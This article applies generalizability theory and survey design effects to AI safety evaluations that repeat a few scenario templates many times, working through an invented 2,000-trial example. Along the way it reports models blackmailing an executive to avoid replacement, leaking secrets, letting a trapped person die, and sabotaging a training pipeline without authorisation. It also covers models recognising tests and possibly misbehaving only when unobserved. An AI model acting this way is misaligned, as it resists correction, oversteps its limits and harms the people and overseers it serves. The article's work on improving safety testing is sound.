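# Generalizability theory for AI safety evaluations built from a few scenario templates

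## Safety tests that run a few scenarios many times

In an agentic safety test, evaluators give a language model tools such as an email account or a code repository, write a situation in which it could do something harmful, and record whether it does. Many of these tests use a handful of written situations, each of which the evaluators repeat hundreds of times with small changes. This raises the problem of how far a result from a few conditions extends to conditions that nobody tried. Generalizability theory, a body of statistics from educational and psychological testing, deals with that problem.

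### How evaluators build a test

Evaluators start with a template, a base scenario that fixes the setting, the model's role, its tools and the opportunity to misbehave. Papers also call a template a scenario, environment, task or case. Evaluators then fill in or alter the template to produce many variants with different names, details or wording.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used code to generate its scenario variants. The code fills blank fields in the prompts from lists, or adds messages and files to the model's environment. One field sets the scenario's date and has eight possible values. Another implies that a human will or will not review the model's actions.

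A run is one execution of the model on one variant. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can behave well on one run of a variant and badly on the next. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call the record of a run its trajectory in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report on tests by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. The trajectory contains the task prompt, every tool call with the reasoning before it, and the final output. The tools in their exercise only simulated actions, so the agents could not do any real damage.

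A judge (a person, a program or another model) then reads the record and decides whether the run counts as a failure. Seah and colleagues used two judge models alongside human annotators, and counted partial as well as full execution as a failure when a task openly asked for something harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues told their judge models exactly which behaviour to look for in each environment, and revised these instructions until misclassifications were rare. A scored run is a trial, and the failure rate is the share of trials in which the unsafe behaviour occurs.

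### The blackmail scenario and its later uses

The best-known template of this kind comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (the document that accompanies a model's release). The programmer Simon Willison recounts the test in *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in a study of 16 models, also called *Agentic Misalignment*.

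That study has three base scenarios. In the first, the model can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, and in the second, it can leak confidential documents. In the third, the executive is trapped in an overheating server room and the model can cancel the call to emergency services. The headline failure rates are each based on 100 runs. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic emphasized that the tests limited the model's choices to force a decision, so the rates apply to situations where the model had few good options.

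Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a version of the test for the UK institute's open-source evaluation software, has options for varying the scenario, the model's goal and the urgency of its situation. Its maintainers ran each setting ten times and published their results alongside the original ones. Claude Opus 4 scored 90%, against 96% in the original, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30%, against 65%. In the leaking scenario with no urgency, Opus 4 failed in all ten runs, against 57% in the original. If the true rate were 57%, ten failures in ten runs would occur about four times in a thousand, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two versions.

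Other researchers have since reused the scenarios or added to them. *TrustMI* (2026) used the blackmail and leaking scenarios to benchmark a method of controlling how far assistants trust their users. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) introduced a new scenario, on the ground that the existing ones seldom set a company's interests against the law. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 22 models, up to five versions of the instructions and 100 runs per condition, with ten of the models tested on all three scenarios. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs and let the executive die in 11%, which more runs of the blackmail scenario would not have revealed.

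Anthropic's expanded test suite covered blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to the company's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the model often remarked in all three scenarios that it was probably in a test. Because the suite held only "many similar variants of three core scenarios", Anthropic assumed that the model recognised the rest as well and did not treat the results as representative. Having many variants did not help, because a model that recognises one version of a scenario as a test is likely to recognise the others.

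Training can also improve a model's results on the templates more than it improves the behaviour they are meant to measure. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the tests and trained models on good responses to them. The best version of this training cut the average failure rate on three such tests from 22% to about 3%, and nearly tripling the training data cut it to about 1%. Yet training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from the training scenarios it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation,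 where Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Because training on similar scenarios can improve test results without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues found, a perfect score on those templates is weaker evidence about other situations than it looks.

### Why evaluators add runs instead of scenarios

Building a realistic template takes skilled work. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure, needed scenarios from four risk domains. Each scenario required a plausible task that could be completed safely or unsafely, with working tools for both. The benchmark's creators judged it impractical to get these from crowd workers. According to *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), programming the scenario takes the most work, so its builders screen their designs on paper first to avoid wasting effort on weak ones.

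A template may also fail to produce anything to measure. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments and had to rework them until some appeared. They also wanted each environment to accommodate twelve factors that they could switch on and off independently. They think the difficulty of designing such environments was the biggest obstacle to building more that were fundamentally different. The study ended up with 628,653 trials on 23 models but only 11 environments (about 57,000 trials each), some of them variations on the same underlying scenario.

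Once a template works, adding a variant takes a line of code and adding a run takes computing time. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the researchers built and checked each scenario by hand, then generated every variant with code. They ran three of their 16 models only once because they had used up their computing budget. Still, getting a budget for more runs is much easier than creating a good new scenario.

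Language models may change this, since they can write scenarios. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), automatic expansion produced 960 of the benchmark's 1,072 scenarios. Two annotators reviewed 160 of the 960 and agreed on pass or fail for 147. They rated whether each scenario had the right risk label, was realistic and had tools that made sense. Those ratings don't measure how much the scenarios differ from one another. If the 960 are lightly altered copies of the other 112, the benchmark has far fewer templates than its 1,072 scenarios suggest.

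### An invented test with 2,000 trials

The figures below are invented. Suppose evaluators write 8 templates, make 25 variants of each and run the model 10 times on every variant. That gives 8 × 25 × 10 = 2,000 trials, or 250 per template. The model fails in 200 of the 2,000 trials.

| Template (invented test) | Failures in 250 trials | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
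| 4 | 5 | 2% |
| 5 | 15 | 6% |
| 6 | 25 | 10% |
| 7 | 55 | 22% |
| 8 | 100 | 40% |
| All | 200 of 2,000 | 10% |

How precise is the 10%? The usual answer needs a few terms.

Variance measures spread. It is the sum of the squared distances of each value from the average, divided by the number of values less one. For the eight failure rates in the table, the variance is about 203 squared percentage points. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 14 points and is easier to read because it is in the same units as the rates. For single trials, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate. With *p* = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

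The standard error is the standard deviation of a result over imagined repetitions of the whole test. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about any other, the standard error of the overall failure rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{2000}} \approx 0.0067,$$

or 0.67 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. An evaluator who repeated the test over and over, and computed such an interval each time, would catch the true value in about 95% of cases. For the invented test the interval is 10% ± 1.3 points, or 8.7% to 11.3%.

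How to read an interval depends on what counts as repeating the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) are unusually clear about this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study. They ran one fixed scenario 20 times per model, had a judge model sort the transcripts, and wrote that their intervals show how far a rate could move in another 20 runs. In a scenario about sabotaging a training pipeline, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs, which gives an interval from about 76% to 99%. That interval applies only to reruns with the same pipeline, colleagues and quarrel, so it doesn't estimate how often Gemini would interfere with a payroll system.

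The usual formula has the same limit when applied to the invented test, and the larger number of trials makes the limit easier to miss. Only one of the eight templates, the sixth, has a failure rate inside the interval of 8.7% to 11.3%. Three templates produced none of the 200 failures, and the last two produced 155. A ninth template could plausibly have a failure rate of 0% or 40%.

The overall figure is also unreliable. If the evaluators had not thought of template 8, they would have counted 100 failures in 1,750 trials and reported 5.7% ± 1.1 points, an interval that excludes the 10% they found for the same model with all eight templates. If they had doubled the runs on the eight templates and found the same rates, the interval around 10% would have shrunk to ± 0.9 points, but they would know no more about how the model would behave on a ninth.

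The problem is the assumption that trials are independent. In the invented test, a trial picked at random fails 10% of the time. But if one trial has failed, a second trial from the same template fails about 28% of the time, because most failures come from templates 7 and 8. Trials that share a template are therefore positively correlated. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relationship. If the eight templates stand for a larger set of situations, 2,000 such trials carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones, and ± 1.3 points is too narrow.

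### Where generalizability theory comes from

Psychologists and educators faced this problem long before anyone tested AI models. A student's essay mark depends on the student, the question set and the marker. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term, X = T + E, which combines variation from the questions and the markers. In 1963 Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser proposed generalizability theory as a "liberalization" of that theory, and with Nanda they developed it in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later standard treatment. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), writes the new model as X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …, with a separate error term for each source of variation. Generalizability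 theory calls these sources facets. A first study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a second uses those estimates to predict how precise a different design would be, such as one with more questions and fewer markers. In a safety test, the model corresponds to the student, the templates to the essay questions, and the judges to the markers.

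## Which scenarios the result is meant to speak for

The 10% failure rate from the invented test can estimate either how often the model fails on these eight templates or how often it would fail across scenarios of this kind, most of which nobody has written. The estimate is much more precise for the eight templates.

### Benchmark and generalized failure rates

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separate these questions for AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, evaluators often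 report a single figure without making clear which one they are estimating. A safety test likewise has a benchmark failure rate on the templates used and a generalized failure rate across the scenarios those templates stand for.

For the benchmark failure rate, any repetition of the invented test would use the same eight templates, so chance enters only through the trials on them. If the 250 trials on a template are independent, a template with failure rate $p_t$ has a variance of $p_t(1-p_t)/250$, and the standard error of the average over the eight is

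$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8^2}\sum_{t=1}^{8}\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{250}} \approx 0.0060,$$

or 0.60 percentage points. The usual formula gave 0.67 points because it counts the differences between templates as noise. NIST found the same thing on real benchmarks: the simplest formula makes intervals for benchmark accuracy wider than they need to be.

For the generalized failure rate, repeating the test would mean using eight other templates. If templates are random draws from a larger set, the variance of the average is the variance of the template rates divided by eight. The standard error is then √(203/8) ≈ 5.04 points, more than eight times the benchmark rate's 0.60. Ten times as many runs of the same templates would reduce the benchmark rate's standard error to 0.19 points, but the generalized rate's only to 5.01.

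NIST notes that more trials per item add some precision to generalized accuracy. The gain can be large when a model has answered each question only once or twice, because randomness in its answers then adds to the spread between questions. After 250 trials on every template, hardly any of that randomness remains.

### The universe of generalization

The universe of generalization is the full set of conditions, here mainly scenarios, to which the evaluators want their result to apply. When Cronbach and his colleagues proposed generalizability theory, they recast reliability as how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations, so someone has to specify what that universe contains. A description like "scenarios of this kind" is too vague to attach a standard error to.

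*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module built around a hypothetical writing test, distinguishes this universe from the universe of admissible observations. The latter contains the observations an investigator would accept in the G study, which estimates the variance components. The two universes can differ. For example, a developer might run a G study on scenarios from any kind of office work, while a bank considering installing the model cares about scenarios with payments and customer records.

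Each facet of the test is then fixed or random. In the Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory*, items are fixed if the interest lies in the very items on the test, and random if they count as a random sample from a much bigger collection. Whether a facet is fixed therefore depends on the claim, and the same 2,000 trials can serve several claims:

| Claim from the invented test | Templates | Variants | Runs |
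|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails in 10% of runs on these 200 variants | fixed | fixed | random |
| It fails in 10% of runs in these eight situations, whatever names and details fill them | fixed | random | random |
| It fails in 10% of runs in office situations where misbehaving would help it reach its goal | random | random | random |

Judges are also a facet. The judge is fixed if the claim is about failures as one particular judge model counts them, and random if it is about failures as any competent judge would count them.

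Most readers of a safety report want the claim in the bottom row of the table. Of the three claims, it is the only one to which the 5-point standard error applies.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Educational testers have long treated exam questions as a sample. A pupil's score on forty sums matters as an estimate of how the pupil would do on all the sums the syllabus covers. Experimental psychologists were slower to apply this idea to their materials. They treated their participants as a sample of people, but analysed the words or sentences in their experiments as if there were no others. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

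Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the point with two titles for the same imaginary brain-scanning paper. One reports that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The other reports that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the title about nouns and verbs, but an analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the title that lists them. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman had argued years before Clark that many studies of language have "little scientific point" if their conclusions hold only for the materials used.

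The error is common and can be large. Westfall and colleagues picked 100 brain-scanning experiments at random and found that 63 used several stimuli and were clearly meant to generalize beyond them. They also simulated experiments with moderate differences between stimuli, and compared the usual analysis with one that treats stimuli as a sample. Treating stimuli as a sample shrank the standardized effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. When stimuli were few, adding participants made the overstatement worse, and adding runs on a few templates does the same.

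In simulations of language experiments, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that treating words as fixed could, in extreme cases, raise the false-positive rate to at least ten times the intended one. They also found that tests treating both people and words as random are very conservative when the words hardly differ in their effects, so they miss real differences. A safety evaluator would have the same problem if all the templates had failure rates near 10%. But when the rates range from 0% to 40%, as in the invented test, treating the templates as fixed is a much more serious mistake for anyone who wants to generalize beyond them.

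### The objection that no population exists

People write safety templates, usually with a particular danger in mind, and there is no list of all possible scenarios to draw them from. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, a statistics tutorial for psychologists, describes its readers' stimuli as "only a random sample of the stimuli we could have presented". For safety templates, a standard error calculated on that assumption seems to describe random sampling that never happened.

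Statisticians take this objection seriously. Greenland (1990) argues that probabilistic definitions of inferential statistics are easily misread in studies without randomization. He recommends relying more on plain description of the data or using more realistic probability models, and probably both. Psychologists raised a similar complaint against Clark. Schuurman (2011) summarizes replies by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who point out that experimenters do not always sample words randomly and independently, and often carefully match the words in one condition with those in the other. If the matching is good, most of the variation between words cancels out, and the simpler analysis is adequate.

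Matching helps estimate a difference between two conditions, but not an absolute failure rate such as 10%, because there is no second condition to cancel against.

Choosing templates carefully does not make up for failing to select them at random. *The Second Controversy*, an account of a dispute in the history of survey sampling, describes how Gini and Galvani picked 29 of Italy's 214 census districts in the 1920s to match the national averages on seven important variables. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman showed that the 29 districts differed substantially from the country on other important variables. An evaluator who balances templates by industry, tool and type of harm is in a weaker position, because Gini and Galvani had a list of all 214 districts and the evaluator has no such list of scenarios.

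Someone who accepts the objection can still report the benchmark failure rate with its small standard error, but the claim then covers only the eight templates. The objection does not justify using that standard error for a claim about how the model behaves in offices generally, although in practice people tend to use the objection to defend doing so.

### Generalizing from hand-written templates

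There are ways to justify a wider claim without random sampling, and each depends on a judgement that somebody could dispute.

One argument for generalizing to untested templates rests on exchangeability, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, argue that inference always goes from data on some units to a further unit, so what matters is how the new unit relates to the old ones. Units are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change a person's joint probabilities for their results. In the invented test, the eight templates are exchangeable if, before seeing any results, the evaluator would have assigned the same probability to every ordering of the eight failure rates. If that also holds with a ninth template added, the eight results bear on the ninth much as random draws would, even if nobody drew the templates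 at random.

Exchangeability can also hold within groups. Suppose that templates 7 and 8 are the only two in the invented test that contain a threat to replace the model. Their average failure rate is 31%, and the other six average 3%. An evaluator who knows that the ninth template contains such a threat should then start from 31% rather than the overall average of 10%, which isn't typical of either group.

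This approach replaces a false claim about sampling with an openly stated belief, but that belief may be wrong, and the eight results cannot show whether it is. Sometimes the belief is clearly untenable. If eight scenarios are corporate thrillers and the ninth comes from a hospital's actual use of the model, few people would have given all nine the same odds. The number of templates also matters, because Lindley and Novick equate the probability for a new unit with the observed frequency only when there are many units.

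Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey offered a different justification. In a passage reprinted by Jessica (2024) in *Two spans of the bridge of inference*, a post on a statistics blog, they compare inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. The span from the observations to the island is statistical, and the span from the island to the far bank is subject knowledge. In their example, a geneticist experiments on one race of fruit fly. The statistics support conclusions only about that race, but the geneticist will usually, and often wisely, extend them to the whole species or to a larger group of insects.

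The researcher can choose how far the statistical inference reaches and how much is left to subject knowledge. Treating the eight templates as fixed gives a small standard error (0.6 points) but leaves a large gap between those templates and the scenarios of interest. Treating them as a sample of what such a team might write narrows that gap but raises the standard error to 5 points. Cornfield and Tukey thought this trade often worth making, particularly when subject knowledge is weak. The formulas in their *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials* (1956) suit it because they require assumptions only about how researchers select the conditions, not about how the things under study behave.

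Subject knowledge about language models is weak. A geneticist knows a good deal about which traits fruit flies share, but nobody can say with much confidence which features of a blackmail scenario carry over to one involving a payroll system. The bridge analogy shows where an argument is needed but doesn't supply it.

A comment under Jessica's post describes what happens when researchers leave that argument out. The psychology paper "Women Are More Likely to Wear Red or Pink at Peak Fertility" drew on an internet survey and students at one Canadian university. When the commenter questioned how representative these women were, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert answered that the study had never claimed to generalize to all humans, though its title suggests that it does. Headlines about models that blackmail raise the same problem.

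Evaluators can also explicitly define the universe of scenarios. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to define what they want to measure, build a set of prompts that samples all of it, and keep their claims within the scope they have demonstrated. The UK AI Security Institute came close to this in a test of whether models sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built each scenario from four parts: the goal of the research, the method, whether the work threatens to replace the model, and whether the model works alone or with a user. With such a scheme, a team can list every combination and have a computer draw from the list, so that the scenarios tested are an actual sample of the defined universe.

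Somebody still has to pick the scheme's ingredients. In every scenario in that study, the model is a research assistant inside a leading AI company, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage in research settings they did not try. Järviniemi and colleagues also combined random selection with human choice. They built their 11 environments by hand but drew the values of their twelve factors at random, so the random-sample assumption is literally true for those values.

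### Templates tuned until the model fails

All of these justifications concern the chance error from which templates the team happened to write. Writing more templates reduces that error, but not an error common to all of them. Suppose the team's way of writing templates produces an average failure rate of 10%, while the rate in the universe they care about is 2%. Eighty templates with the same spread would bring the standard error down to 1.6 points. The 95% interval would then be about 7% to 13%, which excludes the true rate but looks more trustworthy than an interval from eight templates.

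Choosing templates because models fail on them has this effect. Järviniemi and colleagues, who tuned their own environments this way, think the practice is common and note that the 2025 blackmail study lists such adjustments. They consider it acceptable when the aim is to show that safeguards can fail at all, but it undermines attempts to explain the failures because the analysis becomes circular.

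In their example, evaluators write a scenario that threatens to discontinue the model, and the model doesn't misbehave. They change other details until it does, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. But they had tuned everything else in the scenario with the threat in place, so almost any later change would be likely to lower the rate. This is regression to the mean, in which a result chosen for being extreme tends to be followed by a less extreme one. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model was protecting itself.

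Luck alone can make a chosen template's failure rate look high. In another invented case, suppose a team drafts 20 versions of a template, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs each version ten times. The chance that at least one version fails two or more times is about 83%. If that happens and the team keeps that version, it records a failure rate of at least 20%. Fresh runs would move the estimate back towards 5%, so evaluators should never count the runs they used to choose a template.

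If the chosen version really does provoke more failures than the discarded ones, fresh runs won't correct the inflated rate, because the scenario itself is unusual. Another twenty templates tuned in the same way would be unusual too. The inflated rate is a safe upper limit only if the tuning found the situations in which the model behaves worst, and tuning finds failures only where the team looked.

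Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change to an environment on random combinations of the factors, not just on the combination they expected to be worst, and they picked the models for these trials at random. They think these precautions protect their comparisons between factors, which were the purpose of the study, but they do not expect them to make the environments representative. They say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings.

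They were responding in part to Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who had criticised research on AI scheming as anecdotal and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. Adding more templates would not answer that criticism well, because tuned scenarios without controls are still anecdotes, even if there are a hundred of them.

### Scenarios that one model writes

If one language model writes or acts out every scenario, its habits add another error that the scenarios share. Souly and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by playing the users and inventing the results of tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played this part throughout, including in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. In the standard version of Petri, the model running the test sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave obviously fake results, so the team wrote fixed tools and detailed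 instructions modelled on a real coding assistant.

Some of Sonnet 4.5's habits were harder to spot. Its instructions were to look for misalignment, and it occasionally changed harmless tasks to fit that goal. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of teaching, and the models under test sometimes refused. The team had to remove the instruction from some scenarios to get an ordinary comparison.

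A habit like this affects all the scenarios alike, so a standard error calculated from the spread between them does not include it. The same problem affects benchmarks such as *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, whose scenarios mostly came from automatic expansion. Evaluators can expose the problem by treating the scenarios' author as a facet, which means having a second model, or people, write some of the templates and comparing the failure rates.

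### Models that recognise a test

Models other than Claude Haiku 4.5 also remark that they might be in a test. In the scenarios of Souly and colleagues, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team had no access to its reasoning, so the lack of such remarks shows little.

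A model can recognise a test from the environment (a fake-looking tool result, an odd user) or from the task itself. Souly and colleagues separated these by taking ordinary tasks from their own staff's use of the coding assistant and replaying them in the simulated environment. When the models had to tell the real records from the simulated ones, most did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, and often pointed to the high stakes. Better simulation had largely removed the clues in the environment, so the remaining clues came mainly from the task.

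Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do such high-stakes work in reality. They add that such recognition would do no harm if the same tasks appeared in deployment, where the model would be just as suspicious. This argument holds only if deployment contains such tasks in similar proportions.

How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is a separate question. Models that mentioned a test often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if it were real. Comparing runs with and without such a remark wouldn't show how much recognition matters, since whatever prompted the remark may also have changed the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues have a small piece of cleaner evidence, because they randomly assigned a cue, the name of the tag in which models were to write their reasoning. One of the names is common in published alignment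 tests, and the most capable group of models behaved measurably differently when it appeared. The effect was small, but a familiar tag is a much fainter hint than an implausible plot.

Attempts to keep a model from recognizing a test can also affect which conversations are counted. In Petri, the model running the scenario can rewind the conversation and try another path when the model under test refuses or voices suspicion. A failure rate based on the final paths leaves out the abandoned ones, so Souly and colleagues report results separately for the last path, for any path and as an average over all paths.

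The evaluators confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models, but they warn that a model might sabotage only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, adding scenarios that it also recognises will only make the low failure rate look more certain.

### Test prompts and deployment

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how far test prompts are from ordinary use. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a large set of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on word counts, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of whole sentences gave 0.19 and 0.055. On both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three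 times as similar to one another as to real queries.

These are single requests to a chatbot, not agentic templates, so the figures don't transfer directly, and they cover only ordinary traffic. Kaur points out that the benchmarks could be far from everyday queries and still be close to real attacks, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

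Kaur's logical argument does not depend on a similarity measure. Let *Q* be the distribution of situations in the test and *P* their distribution in deployment, and suppose the model does harm only in some set of situations *A*. If *Q*(*A*) is close to 0 and *P*(*A*) is close to 1, the test will almost certainly find no harm, although the model does harm nearly every time anyone uses it. This deliberately extreme example proves that a clean result puts no limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking *P* to *Q*. The similarity figures suggest that this assumption should be justified.

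Evaluators who know something about deployment can build part of the link. A commenter on Jessica's post recommends poststratification, estimating the rate for each type of case and weighting the types by their share in the population of interest. In the invented test, two of the eight templates include a threat to replace the model. If such threats made up 1% of real situations instead of a quarter, the weighted failure rate would be 0.01 × 31% + 0.99 × 3% ≈ 3.3%, a third of the original figure. The weights have to come from records of actual use. Poststratification can't account for types of situations that no template covers, because the test provides no failure rate for them.

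## How many independent trials the test contains

The invented test's 10% failure rate has a standard error of about 5 points, the same as roughly 35 independent trials would give, since √(0.09/35) ≈ 0.051. The test has 2,000 trials, so each one counts for less than a fiftieth of an independent trial as evidence about scenarios nobody has written. Survey statisticians calculate the 35 from the 2,000 with a short formula that uses only the number of trials per template and how alike those trials are.

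### Deriving the design effect

Suppose a test has *k* templates with *m* trials on each, or *n* = *km* trials in all. Let σ² be the variance of a single trial's score, and let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the scores of two trials from the same template. Assume that trials from different templates are independent.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of each trial with every other trial. (Covariance is correlation before rescaling, in this case the correlation times σ².) The separate variances add up to *n*σ². Each trial shares its template with *m* − 1 others and has a covariance of ρσ² with each of them, so the covariances add up to *n*(*m* − 1)ρσ². The mean is the sum divided by *n*, and its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *n*²:

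$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If the trials were independent, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term that Leslie Kish introduced in *Survey Sampling* (1965). The effective sample size is *n* divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and sharing a template does not increase the variance. If ρ is 1, all trials on a template have the same outcome, the design effect is *m*, and the 2,000 trials have an effective sample size of eight.

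Runs can be correlated even though the model starts each one afresh. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that runs are independent given the task's success probability, and that the correlation comes from drawing the task at random. An evaluator who knows that a run used template 8 learns nothing about the next run from seeing it fail. But if the evaluator treats the template as a random draw, a failure is evidence that the template is a bad one, so the next run will probably fail too. If the claim covers only the eight templates, the correlation and the design effect both disappear.

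The intraclass correlation is also the share of the variance of single trials that comes from differences between templates (a share that a G study separates from those of variants, runs and judges). In the invented test the template rates have a variance of 0.0203 and single trials have a variance of 0.09, so ρ ≈ 0.0203/0.09 ≈ 0.226. The observed rates contain a little noise from the runs, and removing it would lower ρ to 0.217 and raise the effective size by about one trial. With ρ = 0.226,

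$$1+249\times 0.226\approx 57.3,\qquad \frac{2000}{57.3}\approx 35.$$

The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, about 7.6, which takes it from 0.67 points to 5.1.

A correlation of 0.226 isn't especially strong, but the design effect is large because each template has 250 trials. *Who Gets Named* (2026), an audit of when language models name individual people, found a slightly higher correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. It had only 20 responses per prompt, so the design effect was 5.9 and its 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. The audit was not much larger than the invented test, but it spread its responses over 120 prompts instead of eight templates.

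Even a small correlation between trials from the same template can greatly increase the standard error when each template has many trials. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that randomize whole groups of patients, gives an example with a correlation of 0.01. This correlation increases the standard error by 4% with 10 observations per group and more than triples it with 1,000.

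The table keeps the invented test's 8 templates, 250 trials per template and 10% failure rate, and changes only ρ.

| ρ (invented test) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Limit with endless runs | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | none | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 573 | 800 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 149 | 160 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 25.9 | 77 | 80 | 3.4 |
| 0.20 | 50.8 | 39 | 40 | 4.8 |
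| 0.226 | 57.3 | 35 | 35 | 5.1 |
| 0.30 | 75.7 | 26 | 27 | 5.8 |
| 0.50 | 125.5 | 16 | 16 | 7.5 |

### The ceiling on what more runs can buy

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for the effective sample size by *m* shows where the limit in the table comes from:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{k}{\rho+(1-\rho)/m}$$

As *m* grows, (1 − ρ)/*m* shrinks towards zero and the effective size rises towards *k*/ρ without reaching it. For the invented test, this limit is 8/0.226 ≈ 35.4, and the test is already close to it. The first 25 trials per template, 200 in all, are equivalent to 31 independent trials, and the other 1,800 add fewer than four.

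A single template at this correlation could never count for more than 1/0.226 ≈ 4.4 independent trials, even after a million runs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit by calculating how many correlated judgments would match a given number of independent ones. For judgments in one cluster, the number needed goes to infinity as the number of independent judgments times ρ approaches 1. In the paper's data from Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers, allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors practically unchanged because hardly any prompt occurs twice.

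When medical researchers can recruit more patients but not more hospitals, the number of hospitals limits what a trial can detect. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of support workers meant to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%. The region had 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm. Randomizing individual women would have required 385 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To have the same chance when randomizing whole teams, the number of teams per arm must exceed 385 times ρ, the correlation between outcomes within a team. If ρ is 0.005, the minimum is about 2 teams, and 20 teams of 22 women per arm would be enough. If ρ is 0.07, at the top of the range in similar trials, the minimum is about 27, so 20 teams per arm would be too few however many women each team recruited.

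Evaluators can make the same check before building a test. If those running the invented test wanted a standard error of 2 points, they would need 0.09/0.02² = 225 independent trials. Eight templates could not provide that many, however many times each was run, so they would need more than 225 × 0.226 ≈ 51 templates.

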